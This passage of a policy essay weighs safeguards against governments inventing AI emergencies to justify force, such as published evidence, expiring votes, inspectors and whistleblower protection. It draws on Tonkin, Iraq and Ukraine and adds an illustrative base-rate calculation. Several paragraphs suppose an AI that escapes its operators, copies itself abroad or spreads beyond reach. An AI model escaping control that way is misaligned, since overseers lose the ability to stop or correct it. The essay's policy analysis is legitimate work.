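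Evidence about AI would rarely be as easy to show. An accuser could show its secret evidence to a small panel from countries that neither government controls, and publish the rest. The published part should include technical details that outsiders can check, such as network addresses, times and code samples. Security companies around the world could compare these with their own records within hours.

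Such a rule works only if someone has time to examine what the accuser publishes. Soon after seeing the documents, the IAEA discredited the claim that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger, but the war followed anyway. The rule should also give more weight to records that a second organisation holds than to pictures and recordings.

### A vote that expires

Congress repealed its authorisation of the Vietnam War six years after the vote, and its authorisation of the Iraq War after twenty-three. Neither authorisation had an end date. To stop a war it has authorised, Congress generally has to pass a bill and, if the president vetoes it, find a two-thirds majority in both houses. In May 2020 Trump vetoed a measure that would have barred hostilities against Iran without congressional approval, and the Senate failed to override him. If an authorisation has an expiry date, the president has to find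 a majority in Congress to continue the war.

Congress has set a time limit on military force before. In October 1983 it authorised American marines to stay in Lebanon for eighteen months, though Ronald Reagan withdrew them the following February. For an AI emergency, a legislature might authorise force against one named site for thirty days, and let the authority lapse unless inspectors confirmed the danger or members voted again after seeing the inspectors' findings.

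The second vote would mainly prevent a single attack from turning into a long war based on the same untested claim. It would help least against a strike that lasted one night, and it would mean little in Russia or China, where the legislature does not vote against its leaders on such questions.

### Protection for dissenters and whistleblowers

In both 1964 and 2002, some analysts doubted the claims made for war, but most of the people voting never heard from them. Daniel Ellsberg started work at the Pentagon on 4 August 1964 and read Captain Herrick's doubts as they came in. After he leaked the *Pentagon Papers* seven years later, Senator Wayne Morse told him that if he had handed over his evidence in 1964, the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution would never have left committee. Morse may have exaggerated, since few other senators opposed the resolution.

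In January 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator for British intelligence, saw an NSA request for help spying on the undecided members of the Security Council before the vote on Iraq. She leaked it, and the *Observer* published it in March. Prosecutors charged her and dropped the case in 2004.

A better system would name any dissenting agency and give its reason in the short summary that legislators read. An analyst whose superiors refused to do this could go to an inspector general and then to the legislature's intelligence committee. The United States has had a version of this route since 1998, but officials control much of what the committees learn. In an AI case, the people who know most might be engineers at the accused company. California's law protects some of them if they report catastrophic risks, but engineers in a country that punished disclosure would have no such protection.

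Protecting informants also helps people who make up claims get a hearing. Curveball, who invented the story that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, was an informant, and a government listened to him. A whistleblower who says an AI has escaped may be telling the truth, mistaken or paid by another state, so somebody still has to check the claim.

### How the safeguards fare against the earlier cases

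The table applies each safeguard to the claims of 1964, 2002–2003 and 2022. "Would have helped" means the safeguard could have exposed the false claim before force began, or at least before the war grew much larger.

| Safeguard | Gulf of Tonkin | Iraq's weapons | Laboratories in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify and answer | Absent. North Vietnam denied the second attack, and Washington ignored it. Little help | Present. Iraq had to declare its programmes, but its true denials convinced few people. Little help alone | Present under Article V. The United States answered, and Russia dismissed the answer. Little help |
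| Preserved logs | Present but secret. Opening the intercepts to outside linguists would have helped | Weak. Iraq had destroyed weapons without convincing records. Better ones would have helped a great deal | Partly present. Fuller laboratory records might have persuaded undecided governments |
| Standing inspectors | Absent. A search at daylight would have helped | Present and largely right. The governments did not wait | Absent. Inspectors could have answered the claim but not stopped the invasion |
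| Evidence before force | Absent. Publishing the key intercept in Vietnamese would have helped | Partly present. Powell showed evidence, and inspectors disproved some of it before the war | Absent. Russia made its case after invading |
| Vote with an expiry date | Congress voted with no expiry date. A second vote could have limited the war | Both legislatures voted, but without an expiry date. A vote after Blix's last report would have had better evidence | Russia's upper house authorised force on other grounds. No help |
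| Protection for dissenters | Weak. Protected dissent would have helped before the vote | Partly present. The doubts stayed mostly in classified pages. Stronger protection would have helped | No known dissenter came forward. It probably could not have helped in time |

Inspectors look like the strongest safeguard in the Iraqi column, but the invasion still went ahead. Their findings needed to be tied to the decision to use force, for example by a vote that had to wait for them. None of the six safeguards would have prevented the war in Ukraine, because Russia did not need the laboratory claim to start it.

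The safeguards would have been easiest to apply in 1964, when the US government could have checked its own evidence without a treaty or anyone's consent. In an AI emergency, much of the evidence would be in the accused country.

### What a check is worth

A calculation shows what governments gain and risk by checking a claim. All its numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how often such claims would be true.

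Suppose governments announce 100 AI emergencies in other countries, of which 30 are genuine and 70 are fabricated, inflated or mistaken. Suppose also that a check gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the claim is genuine.

| | Check confirms the claim | Check does not confirm it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| False | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

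Of the 34 confirmed claims, 27 are genuine, or about 79 per cent. Of the 66 unconfirmed claims, 3 are genuine, or about 5 per cent. Without the check, a government that attacked on every claim would have been wrong 70 times out of 100.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure, and also on the quality of the check. If only 5 in 100 claims were genuine, a confirmed claim would be genuine only about 32 per cent of the time, because the check would confirm about twice as many false claims as true ones. A check that was right 60 per cent of the time, which might be realistic for a hidden building, would raise a starting figure of 30 per cent only to 39. A second check as good as the original one would raise 79 per cent to about 97 if it used different evidence. Two agencies reading the same intercept would count as one check.

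A government that attacked on all 100 claims would stop all 30 genuine emergencies, if its attacks worked, but would also make 70 wrongful attacks. A government that waited and attacked only on confirmed claims would make 7 wrongful attacks, but it would fail to stop the 3 genuine emergencies that the check did not confirm, plus any of the other 27 that became uncontrollable while it waited.

| Share of the 27 lost during the check | Genuine emergencies lost, out of 30 | How many times worse than a wrongful attack a lost emergency must be before attacking at once is better |
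|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 21 |
| 10 per cent | About 6 | 11 |
| One third | 12 | About 5 |
| Half | 16 or 17 | About 4 |

The last column shows the 63 wrongful attacks that waiting avoids, divided by the number of emergencies it loses. If checks take a few hours, waiting is better unless a lost emergency is at least ten or twenty times as bad as a wrongful attack. If they take weeks and half of all emergencies cannot wait, the case for waiting is much weaker. This is the practical argument for deciding on hashes, contacts and inspection rules before any crisis.

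People who think that failing to stop a real emergency could kill everyone will judge it far more than 21 times as bad as a wrongful attack, and by that calculation they should attack at once. But the same reasoning would justify attacking on almost any claim, however weak. Governments with something to gain would notice and make more false claims, which would lower the share that were genuine. A wrongful attack between nuclear powers might also kill hundreds of millions of people. The calculation also assumes that an attack would work, but it would fail against a system that had already copied itself to other countries.

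### The veto

The most important accusations would probably involve the United States or China. Both have a veto in the Security Council, so either could block a safeguard that needs the Council's approval. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate within ten working days of every veto. The vetoing country is expected to explain itself there, but the debate cannot overturn the veto.

Most of the safeguards don't need the Security Council. Two governments can agree on deadlines for answering. National law can require companies to keep logs and report incidents. A treaty can exclude the accuser and the accused from decisions on inspections, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. But a veto could still block lawful force in a real AI emergency if no attack has occurred. Governments would then need the consent of the state where the system is running, and a trusted inspection would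 be one of the better ways to get it.

### Governments that ignore the rules

Russia ignored the International Court of Justice in 2022, and the United States and Britain invaded Iraq without a new resolution. A government set on attacking would probably also ignore a duty to publish evidence.

A government planning an attack usually needs help from other governments, and they can attach conditions. On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament narrowly failed to approve a plan for American troops to invade Iraq from Turkey, and the Americans had to attack from the south. The refusal changed the course of the war but did not prevent it. Allies could agree in advance to refuse bases, overflight or intelligence for an attack on an AI site that nobody outside the accusing government had checked. The attacker's own officials would also find it easier to object if their orders plainly broke an agreement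 their government had signed.

### An accused government that refuses access

A government's refusal to admit inspectors is evidence of guilt but not proof, because an innocent government may also keep inspectors out to protect its secrets, and a guilty one would give the same reason. In 1993 the IAEA asked to see two sites in North Korea where it suspected the government was hiding evidence of undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and later built nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, obstructed inspectors for years after he had destroyed his chemical and biological weapons.

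Inspectors could first offer easier terms, such as a team without members from the accusing country, a sealed room for rerunning calculations, or a check limited to power and network records. If the government still refused, other countries could stop selling it advanced chips or block traffic from the suspected site at their own borders. These measures could be reversed if the accusation turned out to be false. They would also contain some real emergencies better than bombing, though a country with its own chips and networks could withstand them for a long time.

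### A true emergency taken for a lie

The safeguards make governments more likely to doubt any alarm, including a real one. The United States correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine, but some allies did not believe it until the bombing began. A government that discovered an escaped AI might have only a few days to act, and spend them answering questions about the false claims made before the Iraq war.

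These doubts would exist even without safeguards, and an independent check would give an honest accuser outside support for its claim. Regular contact between governments would help too. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for steadier communication. If Beijing and Washington had already confirmed several minor incidents to each other, each would have more reason to believe the other's report of a serious one.

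The delay while inspectors travel is a harder problem. Governments could reduce the harm with a standstill, in which the accused government disconnects the suspected site from outside networks until inspectors arrive. This would slow an AI's escape, though an innocent government would lose a few days of work. A dishonest accuser might demand repeated standstills to cripple a rival's industry, so the rules would have to limit their number and length, and either exempt essential services such as hospitals or give them a backup.

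In some emergencies even a standstill would fail, because the operators could no longer disconnect anything. If the system had already spread, bombing the data centre would probably come too late. Force would help most while the system was still in one or two buildings and about to get out, but a government inventing an emergency would describe the same situation. A rule that always required waiting for inspectors would sometimes let the system escape. Any government that wanted to attack could use an exception for governments that say they cannot wait.
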